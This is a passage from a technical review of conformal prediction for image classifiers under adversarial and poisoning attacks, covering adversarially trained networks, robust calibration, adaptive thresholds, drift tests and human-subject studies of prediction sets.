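| CIFAR-10 | 47.75%, 2.54 | 50.52%, 2.49 | 48.66%, 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.89%, 14.29 | 26.31%, 12.22 | 27.41%, 15.26 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.41%, 23.73 | 43.69%, 22.82 | 44.61%, 28.89 |
| CUB-200 | 23.34%, 17.75 | 22.30%, 22.29 | 24.01%, 25.01 |

MART was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on all four datasets, but it also gave larger sets on all four. A little of the extra size may come from its coverage, which was up to 1.3 percentage points higher. Under PGD, TRADES also gave larger sets than ordinary adversarial training on all four datasets, although it was more accurate on three of them. Under AutoAttack, its sets were smaller on three datasets.

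A more accurate network can need larger prediction sets, because accuracy measures only how often the true label ranks first. Suppose one network ranks the true label first for 50 of 100 images and second for the other 50. Sets with its top two labels would cover every image. Another network ranks the true label first for 55 images but tenth for the other 45. It is more accurate, but it needs ten labels per set to reach 90% coverage.

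Liu and colleagues also found that the TRADES and MART networks spread their probability more evenly than those with ordinary adversarial training, and they link this higher entropy to the larger sets. Qian and Xing appear to disagree, since they attribute the smaller sets of adversarially trained networks to higher entropy. Both could be right, because Qian and Xing's comparison is with undefended networks. An undefended network under attack is often confidently wrong and leaves almost no probability for the true label, which drives the threshold towards 1, so some extra entropy helps. Once a network resists the attack, spreading the probability further mostly adds wrong labels to the sets.

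### Training for smaller sets

Liu and colleagues used these two observations to design uncertainty-reducing adversarial training, which changes the training objective with an entropy penalty, rank weighting, or both. The entropy penalty discourages the network from spreading its probability over many labels. Rank weighting gives extra weight to images whose true label is near the top but not first. With 100 labels and one of the settings they used, the weight is 1 for an image the network already gets right, about 4.9 for one whose true label comes third, and about 1.4 for one whose true label is halfway down the list. The weighting is meant to focus training on images where a small improvement would shorten the set, rather than on ones where it is unlikely to help.

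They also prove that a rank-weighted training loss is an upper bound on the average set size. The bound includes constants that depend on the network and may be loose, so lowering the loss may not shrink the sets. The experiments are better evidence of whether it does, and the table gives their average set sizes under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
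| Ordinary adversarial training | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| With the entropy penalty | 2.45 | 13.29 | 21.19 | 16.47 |
| With rank weighting | 2.50 | 11.61 | 18.54 | 16.56 |

Rank weighting made the sets about a fifth smaller on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 but hardly changed them on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Adding the entropy penalty to TRADES on Caltech-256 reduced set size the most, from an average of 22.82 labels to 15.03. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images from about 70% to 57%, which is a large loss if most inputs are clean.

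The benefit of rank weighting also depends on the attack's strength. On Caltech-256 under PGD, it reduced the average set size from 43 labels to 35 at a radius of 8/255. At 16/255, the average was 142 labels with rank weighting and 137 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bao and colleagues trained networks against OPSA. They split each training batch in two, used one part to calculate a threshold, and attacked the other part with OPSA. They then adjusted the network to keep the true label above the threshold and as many other labels as possible below it. This simulates calibration during training, so the network learns to produce small sets as well as correct top labels.

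On CIFAR-10, the resulting network's sets averaged 3.11 labels under OPSA, compared with 4.02 for TRADES, the best of the established methods that held up across attacks. On CIFAR-100, the two were almost equal under OPSA, at 32.07 and 32.30, and TRADES had smaller sets under PGD. On mini-ImageNet, the new method's sets averaged 27.55 labels under OPSA, compared with 30.84 for MART, but MART had smaller sets on clean images. Training on CIFAR-10 took about five times as long as it did with TRADES.

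The established methods also performed poorly in these tests. The CIFAR-100 network with ordinary PGD training classified only 24% of clean images correctly, whereas Liu and colleagues' version reached 69%. Under PGD, Liu and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training gave smaller CIFAR-100 sets (23.79 labels) than Bao and colleagues' new method (33.85). The two groups used different networks and scores, and Liu and colleagues started from a network that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. That pretraining may matter more than the training objective.

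### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who trains several networks, each against a different attack, must still decide which one to use. In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) treat this choice as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks an attack from a fixed list to maximize the average set size, and the defender picks a network to minimize it. Either player may choose at random and set the probabilities. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

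For each network, the defender calculates one threshold per attack on the list and keeps the highest. Coverage is then at least 90% whichever listed attack the attacker uses. This guarantee is slightly weaker than that of the earlier rule, which keeps each calibration photograph's highest score. An attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each photograph could push coverage below 90%, because different attacks may push different photographs past the threshold.

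Luo and colleagues tested the approach on small images of colon tissue (PathMNIST, nine classes), abdominal CT scans (OrganAMNIST, 11 classes) and kidney cells (TissueMNIST). The attacks were FGSM (a single gradient step), PGD, SPSA (which needs only the network's outputs) and CW (which searches for the smallest change that causes an error). The attacker could also leave the images unchanged. The table gives average set sizes on the CT scans with the adaptive score and the highest threshold.

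| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | CW | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 | 5.01 |
| Trained against FGSM | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| Trained against PGD | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| Trained against SPSA | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.34 |

If these figures are the payoffs, neither side needs to randomize at equilibrium. The defender uses the network trained against FGSM, the attacker uses PGD, and the sets average 1.47 labels. Any other network would give larger sets under PGD, and any other attack would give smaller sets against the FGSM-trained network. If the defender instead picked uniformly at random among the four networks, the sets would average 3.52 labels under the best attack.

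Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own analysis, where the best strategy was often a single robust network and did better than an equal mix. In the table, though, nearly all the advantage comes from leaving out the network with ordinary training. The three adversarially trained networks differ by about a tenth of a label, so the game adds little once the defender has any of them.

Training the network against FGSM kept the highest threshold from enlarging the sets much on clean images. With ordinary training, covering every listed attack raised the average on clean CT scans from 1.27 labels to 5.01. With training against FGSM, the average stayed at 1.29. On clean colon images, the average rose from 2.19 to 8.05 with ordinary training and from 2.17 to 2.31 with training against FGSM.

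These results may overstate how well the defence works, because in the game the attacker designs each change against the ordinary network and then uses it on whichever network the defender has chosen. An attacker who knew the defender's network could attack it directly and would probably do more damage.

### Unseen attacks

None of these training methods extends the coverage guarantee to new attacks. The guarantee comes from calibration, so a defender who calibrates on PGD can still lose coverage under a new attack, even if training has made the sets small. Training may reduce the loss of coverage, but no theorem establishes by how much.

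The proofs for smoothing and verification hold for any classifier, including an adversarially trained one. A defender can therefore train for small sets and then calibrate for every attack within a radius.

The logic is sound, but how much the user gains depends on the method. RSCP raises the threshold by r/σ for every network, so training can't reduce that increase. Training helps only if it improves the scores on noisy images, which is why Yan and colleagues' retraining for small robust sets worked on CIFAR-100. Training against attacks is no substitute for this retraining, as Luo and colleagues' results show. When they averaged scores over noise, their adversarially trained networks gave sets averaging 1.4 to 1.7 labels on the attacked CT scans. On the colon images, the sets averaged 7.1 to 8.9 of the nine labels, compared with 2.7 to 3.8 when the same networks used ordinary scores.

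Shortcuts can also break the coverage guarantee. Luo and colleagues tested a version of VRCP that tries a limited number of changes to each new image instead of running a verifier. It gave the smallest sets on the CT scans, but with adversarially trained networks its coverage under attack was only about 84% to 89%.

Smoothing also can't give useful sets against changes as large as those Liu and colleagues used in training. A defender who combines smoothing with that training has a proof for very small changes and only test results for larger ones.

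Smoothing also limits how much an attack within its radius can enlarge the set. The bound on how far an attack can raise the true label's score also applies to how far it can lower a wrong label's. In the running example, RSCP's raised threshold is 1.42 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and an attack can lower a score by at most 0.5. A wrong label can therefore enter the set only if its clean score is at most 1.92, which corresponds to an average probability of at least about 0.03. Wolf has an average probability of 0.05, so an attacker might be able to add it and turn {cat, dog, fox} into a full set. If wolf's average probability were 0.01, no attack within the radius could add it.

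## Which attacks fall outside the guarantee?

The proofs for robust prediction sets assume that the attacker stays within the perturbation radius, leaves the calibration data alone and does not choose which inputs the system receives. An attacker who violates any of these assumptions can push coverage below the target, because the proofs no longer apply. A threshold that the user sets only once can also fail against an attacker who keeps changing methods.

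### Changes larger than the radius

With randomized smoothing, the guarantee fades gradually as the attacker goes past the radius. For RCP1, the method that adds noise once, the user can put a larger change into the coverage formula from the smoothing section. With a 90% target and r/σ = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Size of the change | Lowest possible coverage |
|---|---|
| r | 90% |
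| 2r | 78% |
| 3r | 61% |
| 4r | 41% |
| 6r | 11% |

A real attack may do less damage than these worst cases, but measuring that damage requires an attack suited to the method. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested their smoothed methods with a version of PGD designed for averaged scores, because it does more damage to such methods than ordinary PGD. A user who tests these methods with ordinary PGD will probably overestimate their coverage under attack.

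RSCP's worst-case coverage also declines gradually as attacks get larger. Against a change of 2r, its raised threshold gives the same worst-case coverage as the original threshold gives against a change of r, about 75% in the running example.

Without smoothing, coverage can fall much faster, as it did for the ordinary sets in Gendler and colleagues' tests.

Qian and Xing derive an approximate bound on the coverage gap for a defender who calibrates on attacked examples. The bound grows in proportion to the strength of the test attack. With the sensitivity and density used earlier, each extra 0.01 of attack strength can lower coverage by another two percentage points.

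Assuming a larger attack from the start can make the prediction sets much larger. Liu and colleagues tested RSCP with an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, four times the radius that Gendler and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and calibrated on images attacked in the same way. Coverage was good, but the sets contained nearly all the classes.

### Changes of another kind

Some changes that people barely notice are very large in the ℓ2 norm. A sticker measuring 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. If it turns those pixels from black to white, it changes 75 colour values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 8.7, or 35 times a radius of 0.25. For a change of this size, RCP1's lower limit on coverage at σ = 0.5 is practically zero.

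Moving the camera slightly can have a similar effect. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel completely changes a column of 32 pixels, and the ℓ2 norm of that change is about 9.8. Rotations can have this effect too, because they also move edges.

A defender can sometimes cover such changes by listing them. A rotation varies only in its angle, so the defender can rotate each calibration photograph by every angle from −10 to 10 degrees in half-degree steps and keep the highest of the 41 scores. This covers the listed angles but not those in between, unless the defender can also bound how much the score changes from one step to the next. Listing fails for stickers because a 5-by-5 sticker can go in 784 positions on the image, with 256^75 possible patterns at each position.

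Text has no natural equivalent of the ℓ2 norm. A message can instead be represented as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The version of CAS for such data lets the defender set separate limits on how many ones the attacker can add and delete. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" counts as one deletion and one addition. A full rewrite of a message could easily exceed any limits small enough to keep the prediction sets useful.

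The noise also has to flip zeros and ones with different probabilities. If a message contains 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, flipping every entry with a probability of 1% would remove half a word and add about 100 on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues do use different probabilities, but they tested this on a citation network rather than on messages. The representation also ignores word order, which most modern language models use.

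### Tampering with the calibration data

A poisoning attack on the calibration data lowers coverage by making the true labels seem to fit better than they do. This reduces the scores and therefore the threshold, so prediction sets for new inputs omit the true label more often, even if nobody alters those inputs.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. The table shows the most damage an attacker can do with 20 examples if the user recalculates the threshold's rank for the new number of examples.

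| Attack | Resulting threshold among the clean scores | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 901st | 90.0% |
| Add 20 examples with very low scores | 899th | 89.8% |
| Delete the 20 highest-scoring examples | 883rd | 88.2% |
| Replace the 20 highest-scoring examples with very low-scoring ones | 881st | 88.0% |

If the attacker may have altered up to 20 of the 1,000 examples, the 921st smallest score is a safe threshold. At least 921 scores are at or below it, and at least 901 of those come from unaltered examples. The 901st smallest score before any tampering therefore can't be higher, and raising the threshold above that value only adds labels to the prediction sets. The argument holds whether the attacker changed the photographs, the labels or both. If nobody tampered with the data, using the 921st score makes the sets slightly larger and gives average coverage of 92%.

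The defence stops being useful when the attacker can alter about a fraction α of the data. With 1,000 examples, defending against 99 alterations requires using the largest score as the threshold. Defending against 100 would require a still larger score, which does not exist, so every set contains every label. With the 19 animal photographs, the user can tolerate only one alteration.

Accidental contamination does less damage. Suppose each calibration example independently has a probability δ of coming from a bad source. *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) cites a result by Barber and colleagues that replacing α with α(1 − δ) is then sufficient. At δ = 2%, this requires the 903rd smallest score instead of the 921st. The correction is smaller because the bad examples replace clean ones at random, whereas an attacker can pick the 20 that matter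 most.

Collecting more calibration data does not solve the contamination problem if the share of bad data stays the same. Zhang and colleagues studied numerical predictions, where the prediction set is an interval, and found that random sampling error shrinks as the calibration set grows, but the error from contamination may not shrink.

The safe threshold does not stop an attacker who wants larger prediction sets. By raising 20 low scores above the threshold, the attacker can make the 921st smallest score as large as the 941st was before the attack. Coverage rises to about 94%, and users get sets with more wrong labels.

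### Limiting how far each example could have moved

Under the counting argument, an altered score could have had any value before the attack. CAS gives a lower safe threshold if the attacker can change at most k calibration photographs, each by at most r. Smoothing limits how high each photograph's score could have been before the attack. The defender then finds the k photographs whose changes, if undone, would raise the threshold most. Zargarbashi and colleagues write this as an optimization problem that standard software solves in a few minutes.

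Suppose the 19 scores in the running example are averages over noise, the two highest are 0.82 and 0.99, and the attacker may have altered one photograph. The counting argument gives a threshold of 0.99, which admits all four animals for the first photograph. But at r/σ = 0.5, a score of 0.82 could have been at most 0.92 before the attack, and any lower score must have been below 0.92. So the clean threshold was at most 0.92, which gives {cat, dog, fox}.

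Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. Altering a few photographs lowered the coverage of ordinary sets slightly, and altering all of them lowered it substantially. The table shows CAS on clean calibration data, with a correction for the limited number of noisy copies.

| Radius | Photographs the attacker may alter | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 94.6% | 1.84 |
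| 0.12 | All | 97.7% | 3.17 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 94.0% | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | All | 99.6% | 7.32 |

The larger radius matters a great deal when the attacker may alter every photograph, but it makes almost no difference when the attacker may alter only three, because three changes can move the threshold by at most three places, however large they are.

For an attacker who changes labels, the defender needs no smoothing. The classifier already gives a score for every label of each calibration photograph, so the defender can calculate what its score would have been if the true label were different. In these tests on CIFAR-10, the target was 90%:

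| Labels changed | Ordinary coverage, poisoned | CAS coverage, poisoned | CAS set size, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

The study describes calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples. With sets that size, changing one label should cause a drop of no more than about one percentage point, so chance or a smaller calibration set may explain part of the 2.5-point drop.

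To protect against both poisoning and evasion, a defender can calculate the safe threshold and then include in the prediction set every label whose score could have been at or below it before an evasion attack. CAS does not cover attacks that add or delete calibration examples.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

An attacker can change the prediction set for one particular input even when average coverage stays at 90%. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) try to prevent this in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*. They assume an attacker who can add, delete or relabel a limited number of examples. Changing a photograph by any amount counts as one deletion and one addition.

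To protect against tampering with the calibration data, the defender:

1. splits the data into parts, using a rule that depends only on the photograph, such as the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by the number of parts;
2. calculates a threshold from each part;
3. builds one prediction set per threshold for each new photograph;
4. returns the labels that appear in enough of those sets.

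The rule in step 1 ensures that adding or deleting one example affects only one part. If the defender dealt the examples out in order, one deletion near the start would move every later example to a different part.

With 22 parts and a 90% target, a label needs at least 18 votes. This threshold follows from the binomial distribution if each set contains the true label with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Requiring 18 votes would then exclude the true label about 6% of the time, while requiring 19 would exclude it about 17% of the time, which is more than the allowed 10%.

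A label with all 22 votes stays in the final set even if the attacker controls four parts, because it still has 18. An attacker who controls 15 parts can raise a label with two votes only to 17, which is too few to enter the set. The defender can check this for each new photograph to learn how many altered examples its set can withstand.

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images. The worst-case analysis guaranteed that over 93% of the sets would lose no labels if an attacker altered four calibration examples, and that over 87% would gain none if the attacker altered 15. On clean data, coverage was 90.2% and the sets averaged 0.94 labels. At least 6% of the sets must therefore have been empty, and an empty set counts as safe from removal because it has no labels to lose.

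The binomial calculation assumes that the votes are independent, but all 22 sets are for the same photograph. If its true label has a very high score, most of the sets will leave it out. Average coverage could therefore be slightly below 90%, although there is no sign of this in the measured figure.

Each part must contain at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is nine at 90% coverage and 99 at 99% coverage. With 22 parts of equal size, the defender needs at least 198 examples for 90% coverage and 2,178 for 99%, plus extra in case the attacker deletes any.

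### Tampering with the training data

The coverage proof holds for any classifier that stays fixed during calibration, even one trained on poisoned data, but poisoning can still make the prediction sets useless. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first poisoning attacks aimed specifically at conformal prediction, and Scholten and Günnemann report that such attacks can make sets far too large or empty.

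Coverage is at risk if the attacker knows the calibration examples. The attacker could then poison the training data so that the classifier does unusually well on those examples. This would make the threshold too low for other inputs.

Scholten and Günnemann's defence trains a separate classifier on each part of the training data and bases each label's score on how many classifiers vote for it. One altered example can then change only one vote. Accuracy falls because each classifier has less data to learn from. With 100 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier trains on about 500 images instead of 50,000. The table compares the three versions on clean data and under the worst attack.

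| Data the attacker alters | Average set size, clean | Altered examples | Sets from which no attack can remove a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.94 | 4 | Over 93% |
| Training | 3.18 | 4 | Over 34% |
| Both | 3.41 | 3 of each | Over 31% |

The analysis could not protect most of the prediction sets against the poisoning of even four of the 50,000 training images. Training poisoning is harder to guard against because it changes the scores of both the calibration examples and the new photograph. Scholten and Günnemann also note that the loss of accuracy is worse on datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

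Yang and colleagues presented another defence of this type, the ensemble conformal predictor (EnCP), at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, EnCP also splits the data and takes a vote, and protects against a bounded number of altered training or calibration examples.

### Choosing which inputs to submit

An attacker can lower coverage without altering any inputs, by choosing which ones to submit. Suppose coverage is 98% on the easy 80% of inputs and 58% on the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. An attacker who submits only hard inputs gets 58% coverage.

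The more selective an attacker is about which inputs to submit, the lower coverage can fall. A group that makes up a share p of normal inputs can account for all the misses, so its coverage could be as low as 1 − α/p. At α = 0.1, this lower limit is 50% for a group that makes up a fifth of inputs and zero for one that makes up a tenth. An attacker who finds one photograph whose set lacks the true label can submit it repeatedly, and an ordinary prediction set will be wrong every time.

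Robust prediction sets also lose their guarantee when the attacker chooses the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues' definition of robust coverage requires the clean version of the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration data. A photograph picked because it is hard to classify doesn't meet that requirement, even if the attacker then alters it only within the radius. The larger robust sets may still include the true label, but the guarantee no longer applies.

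The obvious solution would be 90% coverage for every individual input. As the first section noted, no method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions, and the reason shows how little a defender can hope for:

1. Take any photograph and any label, such as a photograph of a cat and the label "wolf".
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except for photographs almost exactly like this one, whose true label there is "wolf".
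3. If such photographs are rare enough, a calibration set of any fixed size will almost certainly contain none of them, so the user can't tell the two worlds apart.
4. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input in every world must include "wolf" for this photograph at least 90% of the time in the second world, and therefore also in the real one.

The same argument applies to every label and almost every photograph. Sets would need to average at least 3.6 labels with four animals, and at least 900 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A better classifier would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on accuracy. It requires each exact input to have probability zero, which is realistic for camera images but not for a form with a few tick boxes.

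### Calibrating for groups

Calibrating each group separately offers partial protection. If the user can recognise the hard 20% in advance, for example because they are night-time photographs, a separate threshold gives them at least 90% coverage too. An attacker then can't push coverage below 90% by submitting only night-time photographs, provided they resemble those in the calibration set.

An attacker can still pick the hardest photographs within a group. Smaller groups limit this, but each needs enough calibration examples of its own.

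The user should define the groups by something the attacker can't change. If the system recognises night-time photographs by their brightness, an attacker could brighten one slightly and move it into the daytime group, which has a lower threshold. The time recorded by the camera is a safer basis if the attacker has no access to the camera.

Calibrating by true label avoids this problem, because altering a photograph of a wolf doesn't change its true label. Coverage is still at least 90% when an attacker submits only photographs of wolves, if the photographs are otherwise typical. The user can also raise each label's threshold to allow for attacks within the radius. Neither step protects against an attacker who looks for photographs of wolves that are unusually hard for the classifier.

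### Attacks that change over time

A fixed threshold is a poor match for an attacker who tries something new every week. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting it after every prediction. The system uses a working miss rate α_t in place of α when it calculates the threshold for input t. Once it learns the true label, it updates the rate:

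α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises the rate by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level only if the system misses one input in ten.

The long-run guarantee needs no exchangeability or any other assumption about the inputs. If the working rate falls below zero, the system returns every label and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds one, the system returns an empty set, which always misses, so the rate falls. It therefore never strays more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the updates over T inputs shows that

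|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting rate. With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 inputs, the right-hand side is about 0.018, so coverage is between 88.2% and 91.8%.

The same sum gives a tighter limit on excess misses. For any number of inputs T, the total number of misses is at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, which here is 10% of the inputs plus 21. This holds even if the attacker knows the method and chooses every input.

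However, those misses can come at the worst time. An attacker who can remove the true label from any set except one containing every label could cause 23 misses in a row before the working rate falls below zero. After that, about nine sets in ten would contain every label, and the rest would omit the true one. Coverage would still be 90%, but the sets would be useless. A larger γ shortens the initial run of misses (to three with γ = 0.05) but makes set sizes less stable in normal use.

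The guarantee also ignores which inputs the system misses. In the driving example, it would allow every miss to be a stop sign.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) gave a stronger guarantee in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. Their method sorts past predictions by the threshold used and by input group. The user defines these groups in advance, and they can overlap. Coverage then approaches the target within each group and at each threshold level, even when an attacker picks the inputs one by one.

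Requiring the right coverage at each threshold level rules out the mixture of full sets and wrong ones described above. The full sets would have 100% coverage at their threshold and the wrong ones would have 0% at theirs, so neither level would meet a 90% target. To choose a threshold, the method checks which levels have had too many or too few misses for inputs in the same groups. It then usually picks at random between two neighbouring levels, one with too many misses and the other with too few. The attacker can't exploit the choice because they can't predict it exactly.

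The guarantee is approximate and tightens as a group accumulates inputs. A group with 20 inputs has little protection, so a user who defines hundreds of narrow groups may wait a long time before any of them has meaningful protection.

Both methods need the true label soon after each prediction. This is realistic for a weather forecast but not for a car that drives past a sign and never receives the sign's true label. If people review only the sets with several labels, the system gets no feedback on wrong single-label sets, so it overestimates its coverage and raises its working miss rate. An attacker who can supply false labels, for example by marking junk mail as genuine, can also poison the feedback.

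### Testing whether the data have changed

A user can also keep the ordinary method and run a test that raises an alarm when exchangeability fails. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) introduced one. For each new labelled example, the user calculates a p-value, roughly the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one. If the data are exchangeable and the user breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

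The test then places imaginary bets against this. The user starts with a capital of 1. In one simple version, a p-value of 0.1 or less doubles the capital, and any other p-value multiplies it by 8/9. If the data are exchangeable, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the capital stays the same on average. The capital is then a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches C is at most 1/C. A user who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs.

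A p-value of 0.1 or less corresponds roughly to a miss at 90% coverage. If an attack raises the miss rate to 30%, the capital grows by about 13% per input on average and reaches 100 after roughly 37 labelled inputs. At a miss rate of 15%, it takes about 1,200 inputs to reach 100. At miss rates below about 14.5%, this particular bet loses capital on average and may never raise an alarm.

Detecting smaller shifts requires more cautious bets. In the poisoning example, altering 20 calibration examples raised the miss rate to 12%. With a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.2 after a miss and by about 0.98 otherwise, detecting this increase would typically take about 2,200 labelled inputs. The calculations assume the comparison scores stay representative of clean data. If the user keeps adding scores from attacked examples, the attack gradually looks normal and detection takes longer.

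Without true labels, the user can run the same test on a score that doesn't need them, such as one minus the top label's probability. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs or an attack that makes the classifier less certain. The test should also check for unusually confident predictions, since Kalita and Singh found that attacked images often get higher confidence than clean ones. The test can't detect changes that leave the score's distribution the same.

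An alarm does not identify the cause of the change, and it comes after some of the damage. A user who has a safe fallback, such as sending every case to a person, can switch to it while investigating. If the change is harmless, the user can then recalibrate on recent labelled data.

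## What happens when people and working systems use prediction sets?

Many of the systems above pass difficult cases to a person. That helps only if people decide better with a prediction set than without one, and a coverage guarantee doesn't show that they do. Someone given a set of three labels must still choose among them, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that the theory does not define the best way to choose. Researchers have tested whether prediction sets improve people's decisions in experiments with hundreds or thousands of participants each. None of the experiments below used attacked inputs, so they show how people use sets when nobody is trying to mislead them.

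### Sets compared with a fixed list

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomized trial with 450 people recruited online. They published their plan before collecting data, though they later replaced one dataset and simplified the statistical test. Each person did one of three tasks:

- naming an everyday object photographed from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 labels)
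- choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels)
- saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a politician or a sports team (20 labels)

For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the classifier's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Cresswell and colleagues set the coverage target so the sets would contain the right answer about as often as the three-label lists. They told people this rate but did not show the classifier's probabilities.

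The table gives the effect on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group, if the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Average set size | Sets against no help | Sets against the three-label list |
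|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, the list contained the right answer slightly more often than the set did (94.4% against 91.8%), and people still did better with the set. The sets were shorter on average, and their size also indicated how uncertain the prediction was. The trial can't separate these two advantages.

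The effect on speed was much less consistent. Sets saved significant time only on the names task, and people without help were fastest on the emotion task.

The trial also shows that a person with a prediction set can be less accurate than the classifier alone. On the emotion task, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time, eight percentage points below the classifier's own accuracy. The classifier was also more accurate on the name task. On the object task, people were more accurate than the classifier even without sets.

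The averages also hid some losses in accuracy. The classifier was poor at recognising a few objects, including bandages and batteries, and people tended to identify these less accurately with the sets than without them. Marginal coverage allows this because the misses can be concentrated in a few classes.

People in the study learned the correct answer after each response, so they could work out how far to trust the classifier. This probably made the prediction sets more helpful. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out.

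### Larger sets and unfamiliar images

People were most accurate when the set had one label, and they became slower and less accurate as the sets grew. But people who never saw the sets also did worse on the inputs that had larger sets. Inputs that are hard for the classifier are often hard for people too, so the larger sets did not cause all of the decline.

Cresswell and colleagues therefore repeated the emotion task with 50 new people and a less efficient way of building sets, which raised the average size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. The new group's accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the first group. The difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could explain it. The two groups did about equally well with sets of the same size, but the new group was at a disadvantage because fewer of its sets had only one label.

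In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a harder task, labelling ImageNet photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Each person saw one of four displays: no predictions, the top label with its score, the top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set built for 95% coverage. Everyone could also search the full list of labels. Each person labelled 16 photographs, 12 of which had heavy blur, snow or frost added to make them unfamiliar to the classifier.

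Each of the three displays raised accuracy from 41% to between 63% and 66%. The differences between displays depended on the photograph. On the easy corrupted photographs, people were right 89.6% of the time with the top label, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with the prediction set. The top label was correct for all of these photographs, so extra labels could only distract people.

The classifier's first choice was almost always wrong on the hard corrupted photographs. The table gives estimated accuracy for two groups of these photographs, split by prediction set size.

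| Average set size | No predictions | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 90.8 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first row, the set was clearly the most useful display. In the second, the set listed about 91 labels and did not help, since people with no predictions did just as well as people shown the set. People shown the top ten labels did much worse, probably because they trusted the list although it held the right label for only 20% of these photographs. Each row covers only ten photographs, which may explain why people without help did so much better in the second.

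Set size also mattered for ordinary photographs. On the hard ones, people with sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. Coverage was 90% in both groups. When people with sets got an ordinary photograph wrong, the right label was in the set about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading a long list takes effort and that people settle for a plausible answer. People with sets or the top ten labels also took slightly longer to complete the study than the others.

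These results are limited evidence about attacks, even though the photographs were unfamiliar. The sets still worked because they grew and still contained the right label for 90% of the hard corrupted photographs, although Zhang and colleagues mention that coverage was nearer 80% for other selections of corrupted images. An evasion attack can remove the right label from a set while leaving the set small. Heavy blur also makes a photograph harder for people to recognize, whereas a successful attack leaves it looking the same. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks such as PGD to future work.

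### Making people choose from the set

People who are allowed to ignore a prediction set may misjudge when to do so. A strict design instead requires them to pick a label from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared this with a lenient design, in which people could also choose "Other" and then any label outside the set. Both designs allowed every label if the set was empty. The study's 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories.

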